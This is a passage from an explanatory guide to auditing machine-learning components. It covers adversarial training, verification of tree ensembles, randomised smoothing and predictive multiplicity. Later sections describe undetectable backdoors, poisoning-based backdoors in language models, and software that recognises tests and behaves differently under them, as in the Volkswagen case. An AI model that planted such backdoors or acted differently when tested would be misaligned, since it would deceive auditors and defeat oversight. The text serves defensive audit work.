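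Auditors also have to decide which fields an applicant can edit. Zeng and colleagues assume that borrowers can influence their stated income but not their credit bureau records. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) let their attacks change card balances and card use, which lenders usually get from a bureau. Both choices are defensible, because an applicant can't edit the bureau's records directly but can change a recorded balance for a week by repaying €1,400.

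For the invoice classifier, the supplier controls the amount, the date and the wording. The company's own database determines whether the supplier is new, and no outsider can edit that field. But a fraudster might take over an old supplier's email account and benefit from its history, so the auditor should test that case as well.

### Training on altered records

Developers can make a model harder to fool by adding altered records to its training data, a method called adversarial training. Niewzwaag and colleagues tried this on Lending Club data with logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. In the altered training sets, 20% of the records came from an attack. The table shows how many of every 1,000 defaulting borrowers the logistic regression correctly identified.

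| Training data | Unaltered records | Changes of a fixed size | Changes that just cross the boundary | Random extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 758 | 650 | 562 | 737 |
| With fixed-size changes | 710 | 868 | 745 | 687 |
| With boundary-crossing changes | 765 | 813 | 768 | 741 |
| With a mixture | 746 | 834 | 759 | 722 |

With ordinary training, boundary-crossing attacks let almost 200 more defaulters through. After training on fixed-size changes, the model caught 868 defaulters who had altered their records but only 710 who hadn't, so altering the records apparently made defaulters easier to catch.

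Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the fixed-size attack shifts the data in a way the model learns to recognise. The results for good loans were the same on the unaltered and attacked test data, which suggests that the attack altered only the defaulters' records. Any sign of alteration would then identify a defaulter. In practice, people who repay their loans sometimes exaggerate their incomes too, and a defaulter could make a smaller change.

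The boundary-crossing changes vary in size, so they leave less of a pattern. Training on them brought the number of defaulters caught under that attack from 562 back to 768, about the same as without an attack. The model wrongly flagged slightly more good borrowers, 174 of every 1,000 instead of 161. Only the fixed-size training clearly failed to protect against random extreme values, where it caught 50 fewer defaulters than ordinary training. The study recommends training on a mixture of changes when a lender doesn't know what attackers will try, though for logistic regression the boundary-crossing changes alone worked about as well. The study didn't test any tree models.

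Kantchelian and colleagues earlier tried a similar method on boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, their program altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to fool the current model, then trained on the altered images. The finished model was slightly more accurate than before, and of all the models tested, it was the hardest to fool by changing a few pixels. But it was easier to fool than the original trees when the researchers measured the total size of the changes instead of the number of pixels changed.

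A less computationally demanding defence is to cut off extreme values before they reach the model. In FraudBench this made no difference on the loan data, because the attack moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, while the filter acted only on values more than three standard deviations from the average.

### Proving that no change will work

Defenders of deterministic models have a good reply to all this. A frozen classifier is a fixed mathematical function, so it may be possible to prove that no change of a given kind will fool it. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, state what such a proof has to establish. A classifier $g$ is robust on a record $x$ with correct label $y$ if

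$$g(z) = y \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } A(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of all records that the attacker could turn $x$ into, including $x$ itself. This is much stronger than a test. If an auditor tries 10,000 changes and none works, the next one still might. A proof covers every change in the set, even if there are infinitely many.

For the linear credit score, adding up the largest possible gains was enough. Trees are harder because a change that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt in another. Take a fraudulent invoice for €1,840 whose amount the fraudster can move by up to €50 in either direction. A classifier with two trees flags an invoice if their outputs add up to more than zero:

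- The first tree gives −0.1 for amounts below €1,800 and 0.2 otherwise.
- The second tree gives −0.1 for amounts above €1,880 and 0.2 otherwise.

At €1,840 the total is 0.4. The lowest total the fraudster can reach is 0.1, so the classifier will flag this invoice whatever the fraudster does to the amount. The lowest outputs of the two trees add up to −0.2, which would get the invoice through, but no amount produces both outputs, because one requires an amount below €1,800 and the other an amount above €1,880.

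Some verification programs add up each tree's lowest output. They never miss a real weakness, but they raise false alarms like this one. An exact program has to work out which outputs can occur together, and 300 trees with eight possible outputs each have about 10^271 combinations.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a positive total is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general. They converted a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into trees. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the aim is to choose which letters are true so that every clause holds. With 13 clauses, for example, there are 13 trees, each of which gives 1 if its clause holds and −13 if it doesn't. The total is 13 if every clause holds and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause fails. A program that could always find a positive total would therefore solve the puzzle.

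A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and a fast method for solving it in every case would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows whether such a method exists.

A problem that is hard in general can still be manageable for the models people use. Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote the search as a set of equations and inequalities that a standard optimisation program can solve. A yes-or-no variable represents each threshold, and extra conditions rule out contradictions such as an amount both below €1,800 and above €1,880. The program finds the smallest change that flips the decision. If the attacker can't make a change that large, the decision is safe. This worked for an ordinary ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees. For the ensemble trained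 on altered images, the program hadn't finished after a day, so the model that was better protected against few-pixel changes was also harder to verify.

### Trees designed for verification

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting how developers build the trees. In their "large-spread" ensembles, thresholds on the same field in different trees must differ by more than twice as much as the attacker can change that field. If the fraudster can change the amount by €50, thresholds on the amount in different trees must be more than €100 apart. The two-tree example doesn't qualify, because €1,800 and €1,880 are only €80 apart.

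With this spacing, a change to any one field can affect at most one tree. The fraudster can therefore cause the worst outcome in every tree at once, so the program can safely add those outcomes up. Suppose an invoice has a raw score of 1.4 and the company flags anything above 0.5. If the worst changes in all the trees lower the score by a total of 0.7, it can't fall below 0.7, and the invoice is certain to stay flagged. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees.

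The calculation is this easy only when the attacker has a separate limit for each field. If the limit is on the number of fields changed or on the total change, the attacker has to decide which trees to use it on, and the problem is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. It is similar to choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. A standard method works through the trees one at a time, keeping the best result for each amount of the limit used so far. For 300 trees with up to 64 outputs each and an attacker who can change three fields, that takes roughly 300 × 3 × 64 = 57,600 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

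Under the spacing rule, each tree uses up some of the thresholds available to later trees, so training may have to stop early. Calzavara and colleagues still found the models accurate enough for practical use on two image datasets and one web spam dataset, and their program was up to about 100 times as fast as existing ones.

The method may suit invoices less well. Every tree that uses a yes-or-no field such as "new supplier" splits it at the same point, so under the spacing rule only one tree could use it. The company could reasonably drop the rule for fields that a fraudster can't change, since those fields can't cause a conflict between trees.

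Proofs like these require the frozen model to be a fixed function, which is an advantage of determinism. Certificates also exist for models with added noise, but they usually hold only with a stated probability. A proof also covers only the changes the auditor listed. If the auditor allowed for changes of up to €50 and a fraudster splits one €1,840 invoice into two for €920, the proof doesn't apply to either new invoice.

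The auditor could run a verification program on 200 confirmed frauds from past years, allowing changes of up to €50 in the amount and five days in the date. The classifier might miss 20 of them without any changes. For another 30, the program might find a change that makes the classifier miss the fraud, and for the remaining 150 it might prove that no such change exists. The company would then know that a quarter of its known frauds could get past the classifier, either unchanged or with changes within those limits, and it would have 30 new invoices to add to its tests.

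## Using randomness to test and to certify a component

Exact proofs that no small change will fool a classifier are practical for some tree ensembles, but they take too long for large neural networks such as modern text recognisers. Adding random noise to the input makes a statistical guarantee possible for classifiers of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest possible version of this guarantee for normally distributed noise.

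### How randomised smoothing works

The recogniser has to decide whether the first digit of the amount on the €1,840 invoice is a 1 or a 7. With randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each. It runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer.

A rule with only one field shows why this helps. Suppose a rule flags every invoice above €2,000, and an invoice arrives for €2,050. The software makes many copies of the invoice and adds random noise with a standard deviation of €100 to the amount in each. The noisy amount is above €2,000 in 69% of the copies, so the majority answer is to flag the invoice. If a fraudster lowers the original amount by €30, 58% of the copies are still above the threshold, so the majority answer stays the same. It changes only if the fraudster lowers the amount by more than €50.

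Someone who had never seen the rule could have worked out the €50 from the 69%. In a normal distribution, 69% of values lie below a point half a standard deviation above the mean, and half of €100 is €50.

Most classifiers have far more complicated boundaries than a single threshold. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, so the same calculation gives a safe distance for any classifier. If the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ under noise, and every other answer has a probability of at most $p_B$, the majority answer can't change for any alteration smaller than

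$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier reads "1" in 99% of the noisy copies and "7" in 1%. Then

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

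The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers any alteration that changes 100 pixels by up to 11% of the range from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by up to 3.6%. The table shows the lowest possible share of copies read as "1", given the worst possible classifier and the cleverest attacker.

| Size of the alteration | Lowest possible share read as "1" |
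|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

The certificate shows that the answer won't change, but not that the answer is right. If the classifier misread the digit as "7" in 99% of the noisy copies, the wrong answer would get the same radius of 1.16. Auditors should therefore measure certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and can certify at a given radius.

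### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a sample:

1. Run the classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Calculate a lower limit for $p_A$ that is correct with 99.9% confidence, and set $p_B$ to one minus that limit.
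4. If the limit is above one half, return the answer and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If "1" appears in 99,100 of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit is about 0.99, as in the example. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most one in 1,000.

Certifying a large radius takes many copies, because even getting the same answer from every copy doesn't prove that $p_A$ is exactly 1. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the software can certify a radius of at most 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because 100 copies were enough.

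Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate, because noise hides details. The table shows the results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a classifier that only has to tell ten digits apart should do better. But a digit on a scanned invoice may be only 20 pixels high, and heavy noise could make it unreadable.

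### Whether a smoothed classifier counts as deterministic

The ideal smoothed classifier is a fixed function that returns each image's most probable answer under noise. Software that could classify infinitely many noisy copies of an image would always return that answer. Real software classifies a finite number, so when two answers are nearly tied, it may return different ones for the same image on different runs.

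Read literally, the draft European rule on identical outputs would exclude such a classifier from critical uses unless the manufacturer fixed the seed. It would allow the same classifier without smoothing, even though that version lacks the guarantee against altered images.

Security is another reason to fix the seed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that an attacker can send the same image to a random classifier repeatedly until it makes a mistake. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Suppose the classifier reads an altered digit correctly in 60% of noisy copies, and the software takes the majority reading of 100 copies. The majority is wrong about 1.7% of the time, but a fraudster who sends the image 100 times has an 82% chance of getting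 at least one wrong reading. Fixing the seed removes the benefit of resending the image, because every attempt gives the same answer.

Abstaining also solves most of this problem. Lucas and colleagues took the most common answer however narrow the vote. The prediction method by Cohen and colleagues returns an answer only if the vote is clearly one-sided. With 100 copies and an error limit of 0.1%, at least 67 copies must favour the leading answer. In the 60% example, the software would abstain about nine times in ten and almost never return the wrong digit. An attacker could still alter images to make the software abstain, which would give the clerks more work.

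If the seed is permanently fixed, an attacker who learns it can design an image for exactly those noise patterns. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, assume that the software draws new noise for every query and that the attacker can't know it in advance. The company could also draw new noise for every query and record each seed after using it. An auditor could then replay any past reading exactly, although two submissions of the same image might still get different answers.

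### The method in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly tried to reduce the computation smoothing needs and improve its accuracy. Low noise gives good accuracy at small radii and high noise at large ones, but no single level does well at both. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose a noise level for each image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17.1% in relative terms at a radius of 1.0. On a smaller image set, it increased the computation per prediction by about 60%.

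*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of the repeated runs. It runs the network once, uses a simplified formula to approximate how noise would affect the output, and draws the random samples from that formula. This made certification almost ten times as fast on ordinary hardware and up to 494 times as fast on small devices. However, the confidence limit then applies to the formula's probabilities, so an auditor should check on some images that those probabilities match the network's behaviour under real noise.

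Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the cost by weakening the guarantee. Their method tunes a cheap test on a sample of ordinary inputs. On average, the cases in which an attacker has changed the prediction and the test still approves it make up at most a chosen share of all future inputs. With the limit at 5% and a small radius of 0.14, the results on ImageNet were:

| Method | Runs per image | Images certified |
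|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56% |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects the image | 829 | 72% |

The weaker guarantee applies to the average over inputs as they normally arrive, not to any particular input or group. A fraudster choosing which invoices to alter might find a kind that the quick test usually gets wrong. The guarantee is therefore more useful for estimating the overall risk than for protecting a single large payment.

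*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing, which was designed for classifiers, to models that answer questions about images. The software makes noisy copies of the image, asks the model the same question about each one, uses another language model to group answers with the same meaning, and takes the largest group as the result. The researchers also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual would be enough, with little loss of accuracy.

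The model that groups the answers can make mistakes. If there are two possible answers and the grouping is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, an observed share $q$ corresponds to a true share of

$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For example, an observed share of 93% and an error rate of 5% give a true share of about 98%. As long as the error rate is below one half, mistakes make a majority look closer to 50% than it is, so using the observed share is the cautious choice. The invoice company wouldn't need a second model to compare amounts, because ordinary code can check whether two numbers are equal.

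This guarantee covers changes to the image but not to the text of the question. Text is harder, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) discusses, because it consists of separate tokens and there is no obvious way to add 0.3 to a word. The SmoothLLM method changes random characters in the prompt instead. Its original guarantee assumed that a malicious prompt always stops working once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate of such prompts falls gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a probability.

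For the invoice system, smoothing is therefore best suited to the recogniser. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that certification suits individual perception components but remains difficult for a whole system that reads an image and writes a reply.

### Random defences that failed

Several earlier defences also relied on randomness, but they only made attacks look harder. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. If the network changes randomly on every run, the gradient changes too, and an attack that uses one run at a time may keep changing direction and make little progress.

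The attacker can solve this by averaging many runs. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the error by 0.1 on average, but the measured effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. One run gives the right direction only 54% of the time, while the average of 1,000 runs gives it 99.9% of the time.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this and similar techniques to attack nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless, though not always through randomness. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

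One of the random defences resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off random parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero as well, by averaging ten runs at each step of their attack.

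Randomised smoothing comes with a proof that covers every alteration within the radius, so its guarantee doesn't depend on any attack failing. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the model's weights and the noise level and averages over a million runs. The failed defences had no such proof, and the only evidence for them was that certain attacks hadn't worked. Athalye and colleagues left defences with provable guarantees out of their study.

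Smoothing's protection also comes mainly from combining many noisy copies of an input, not from keeping the noise unpredictable. Lucas and colleagues attacked one version of smoothing that used fixed noise and another that used fresh noise, and the two were about equally robust once each used five or more copies. Unpredictability mattered more for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between three fixed patterns matched the result with fresh noise.

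An auditor can look for signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. Athalye and colleagues list several, such as random guessing that finds errors when a gradient attack finds none, or an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. An attacker with no limit could replace the whole image, so a failure shows that something is wrong with the attack. Lucas and colleagues argue that deterministic defences are easier to evaluate, partly because an auditor can search the area around an image systematically and get the same answer each time they test a given point.

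### Tests that a component can recognise

Randomness is also useful for choosing what to test, because people who know a test in advance can build a product that detects it. In the United States, regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised this test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running.

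During the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

The software followed fixed rules, so a car would have passed the standard test however many times the regulator repeated it. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board.

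A supplier of invoice software could cheat in a similar way if it knew which 300 invoices the auditor would use. It might also do so unintentionally, since developers who keep adjusting a component until it passes a known test may fix only the cases in that test. Suppose the component gets 3% of all invoices wrong but none of the 300 known ones. The known test will never reveal the errors, but a fresh random sample of 300 would miss them all less than once in 9,000 audits.

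An auditor can select test cases at random in a way that others can check. The company could first hand over a frozen copy of the software and a numbered list of last quarter's 3,000 invoices. The auditor would then use a seed that nobody could have predicted, such as that evening's lottery numbers, to pick 300 invoices. Anyone could later rerun the selection and confirm that the auditor hadn't chosen convenient cases.

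Choosing cases at random isn't enough if the software can detect the conditions of the test. Volkswagen's software responded to the steering wheel as well as the speeds, so it might still have detected a test that used random speeds on the same rollers. If all the test invoices arrive from the auditor's email address on a Sunday, a component could treat them differently from real ones. The auditor should send the test invoices through the usual channel, mixed with the day's ordinary invoices, and arrange for someone to stop any resulting payments.

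An auditor can still use a fixed set of invoices to compare two versions of a component, and a fresh, unannounced sample to estimate the failure rate.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Random tests find common failures but can miss extremely rare ones, and a dishonest developer can make failures as rare as they like. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company can guarantee approval to rejected applicants by selling them a tiny change to their details, such as new last digits for the loan amount.

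Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results about such backdoors. The first concerns auditors who can run a classifier but not inspect it. A dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient test by these auditors will find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

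The second result applies to auditors who can also inspect the weights and training data, but only for certain simple neural networks. In those networks, no efficient method can tell a network with the backdoor from an honestly trained one. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

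The word "efficient" matters in both results because an auditor with unlimited time could try every input. Even a small black-and-white scan has far too many possible versions for a real auditor to try. If a backdoor responds to one input in 10²⁰, an auditor who runs a billion random inputs has about one chance in 100 billion of triggering it.

Determinism doesn't help the auditor here. A classifier with a backdoor can be deterministic, pass every replay and have the same failure rate as one without a backdoor. The results also limit what anyone can certify. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a backdoored version could be impossible to distinguish from them with efficient tests, even though a tiny change to any input would make it misclassify that input.

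The proofs for tree ensembles designed for verification remain valid. If a program has checked every allowed change to an invoice and found that none alters the decision, no backdoor can use those changes on that invoice. The theorem about inspecting the model covers particular neural networks, and if its assumptions hold, no efficient check of this kind can exist for them.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out a practical weakness in the second result. For one of the 2022 backdoors, an attacker without the key could efficiently do better than someone who had it, so the backdoor gave its owner no real advantage. The 2026 paper describes backdoors in deep networks that provably give the owner an exponentially large advantage.

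### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Smoothing can disable some backdoors, because an alteration smaller than the certified radius can't change the majority answer, whoever built the classifier. But the attacker may use a larger alteration, or may corrupt the classifier's answers for every image near a chosen one. In the second case the majority answer is wrong, and the certificate guarantees only that small alterations won't change it.

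In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose running the model on random inputs from its whole input range instead of inputs close to the suspicious one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last four digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 1,840 and 640 safely, a user can pick a random number, say 3,127, and use the program to compute 1,840 + 3,127, which is 4,967, and 640 − 3,127, which wraps around at 10,000 to give 7,513. The program then adds these two results, which gives 12,480, or 2,480 when only the last four digits are kept. That is the right answer, and the program never had to add 1,840 and 640 directly. One of the three steps will sometimes go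 wrong, but repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

A similar method works for a model if the relationship it is supposed to learn is close to a straight line. Suppose the true fraud score is 0.1 plus 0.2 for every €1,000, and a backdoor makes the model return 0 for one particular €1,840 invoice. The company asks for the scores at two random amounts, say €1,000 and €3,000, and gets 0.3 and 0.7. The line through these points gives 0.468 at €1,840, which is the correct score. The company repeats this with other random amounts and takes the median of the estimates, in case the attacker has corrupted some of the model's other scores too.

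Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of this method work for relationships close to a straight line or a polynomial, and for some others, including shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see inside the model. The method's assumption is about the real world, which the attacker can't control, not the model.

The basic method needs a very accurate model, because extending the line beyond the two points magnifies the model's errors. With ten fields, the theorem guarantees a score within 0.1 only if the model is within 0.0005 of the straight line on most inputs. Fraud probably doesn't follow a straight line that closely, and if it did, the company could easily fit its own formula. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work in practice.

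A more recent result shows that some backdoors can't stay hidden from a defender who has enough information. In many attacks, the attacker adds examples to the training data and labels them according to a secret rule, which the model then learns. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that if the training method can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, the defender can learn it the same way from a similar number of examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

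Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. The defender still needs examples labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, and these may be very hard to find. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 results.

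The invoice company can avoid most of this risk for its classifier by having the training checked instead of trusting an outside supplier. Boosted trees train quickly on ordinary computers, so the company can choose the seed itself, record the data and software versions, and have an auditor repeat the training. If the training is deterministic, the auditor should get exactly the same trees, and any difference needs an explanation. The company can't do this for a language model it rents, so it still needs a person to confirm new or changed bank accounts.

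## Auditing again after retraining or an update

Training the classifier with another seed would have produced different trees from the same data, and the company would probably have had no reason to prefer either set. The frozen classifier is deterministic, but it is one draw from a random process, and retraining usually produces a new draw.

Randomness enters training in several places. A neural network such as the text recogniser starts with random weights, and the software shows it the training examples in random order. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) identifies these as the two main ways a seed affects a language model during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Boosted trees have no starting weights, but the software often builds each tree from a random selection of invoices and fields. The training data are also a sample, so if staff had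 investigated a different 500 invoices last year, the classifier would have learned from different frauds, even with the same seed.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 applicants, and each makes 50 errors. Both are 95% accurate. If the only decisions are "approve" and "reject", two models that are wrong about the same applicant must give the same wrong answer. They therefore disagree on

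$$50 + 50 - 2k$$

applicants, where $k$ is the number of errors they share. If they share all 50, they never disagree. If they share none, they disagree on 100 people, twice as many as either model gets wrong. With a third possible decision, such as "refer to a manager", they could also be wrong about the same applicant in different ways.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models perform about equally well but decide some cases differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed two measures of it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one equally good model would decide differently from the model in use. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the owner switched to one of those models.

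"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight American datasets about rearrest and missed court dates. It counted a linear model as equally good if its error rate was at most one percentage point above the lowest possible. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the well-known COMPAS dataset, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The best model for that dataset was wrong about a third of the time, so equally good models could disagree on many predictions.

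Marx and colleagues used an optimisation program that searched for conflicting models. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. An auditor who retrains a model a few times will therefore tend to underestimate how many decisions depend on the choice of model.

Ordinary retraining may still change far fewer decisions than the ambiguity suggests, because ambiguity counts a person if even one model disagrees. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate scoring models from Catalan prison records. About 30% of people received conflicting predictions, but two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most disagreements involved people near the threshold. Singh and Castillo required every model to have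 similar error rates across groups and to lower the risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have made the models more alike.

Credit models show a similar pattern. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, trained up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets and compared the best model with those that performed nearly as well. On average, these disagreed with the best model on 6% of cases with the more common outcome and 14% of cases with the rarer one, such as default. Disagreement was very rare where the models' average confidence was above 90%, but its rate was between 50% and 80% near the decision threshold. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in quality, since the study accepted models with an AUC of 0.74 when the best model had 0.78.

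### When the ordinary test can't separate the models

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The models that did best on ordinary images were not reliably the best on altered ones.

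Individual answers varied much more than accuracy did. On average, any two of the 50 models disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of images from a set that showed everyday objects in unusual settings. D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in a model for detecting eye disease. Ten versions performed similarly on photographs from camera types in the training data but differed more on photographs from a type missing from it.

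The company's recogniser could have the same weakness. After retraining, it might read clean scans as well as before but read phone photographs less accurately. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. The auditor therefore has to repeat the tests on photocopies and photographs after each retraining, even if nobody changed the training program.

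A language model's behavior also depends on its random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the seed used in fine-tuning significantly affects both a model's overall scores and its answers to individual questions.

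### Arbitrary decisions or a chance to choose

People disagree about what multiplicity means for someone a model has turned down. On one view, the decision is arbitrary. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls it a "crisis of justifiability" when one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. The applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used the first model.

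*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that if many models are equally accurate, some probably treat groups more equally than the one a company trained first, so the company should look for them. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) rejects the word "arbitrary" for such models, defining a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that definition, no equally good model is arbitrary, though using a single one everywhere may be unfair for other reasons.

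Both views can be right about the same company. Suppose it trains 20 fraud classifiers with the same accuracy, and they wrongly flag between 3% and 6% of honest new suppliers. If it uses whichever classifier it trained first, it can't give a good reason for flagging a supplier that most of the others would have passed. It can if it picks the classifier with the lowest rate of wrong flags and records why. It should then check that rate on new invoices, because the best of 20 results is partly luck.

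Choosing a good model doesn't stop comparable models from disagreeing about suppliers near the threshold. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggest calculating a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of comparable models that disagree with the majority. If 70 models approve an applicant and 30 reject them, the ratio is 0.3. They argue that this would help providers meet the EU AI Act's requirement to report accuracy for "specific persons", though the Act doesn't specify how to select those persons.

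To find the conflicts, the auditor has to vary the training data as well as the seed. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict. They trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, with various seeds and settings, but missed much of the conflict. They found most of it with 200 trees trained on random resamples of the data.

Singh and Castillo resolve conflicts between their models by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model produces. This reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The policy makes sense where the law favours the individual in cases of doubt. In fraud detection it would help fraudsters, who would need to fool only one model, so the invoice company should send invoices on which its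 models disagree to a clerk.

A human reviewer may prevent the choice of model from affecting the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different past data, put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random, and a more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. These officers were experts who also read essays and references, whereas a payment system that automatically rejects every invoice scoring above 0.7 has no human reviewer.

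### What to do after an update

Regulators' change control requires a company to know when a component has changed and to assess the effect. For the invoice classifier, the work has five steps:

1. Freeze the new version and compute a cryptographic digest of its weights, software and settings, so that everyone can confirm which version the auditor tested.
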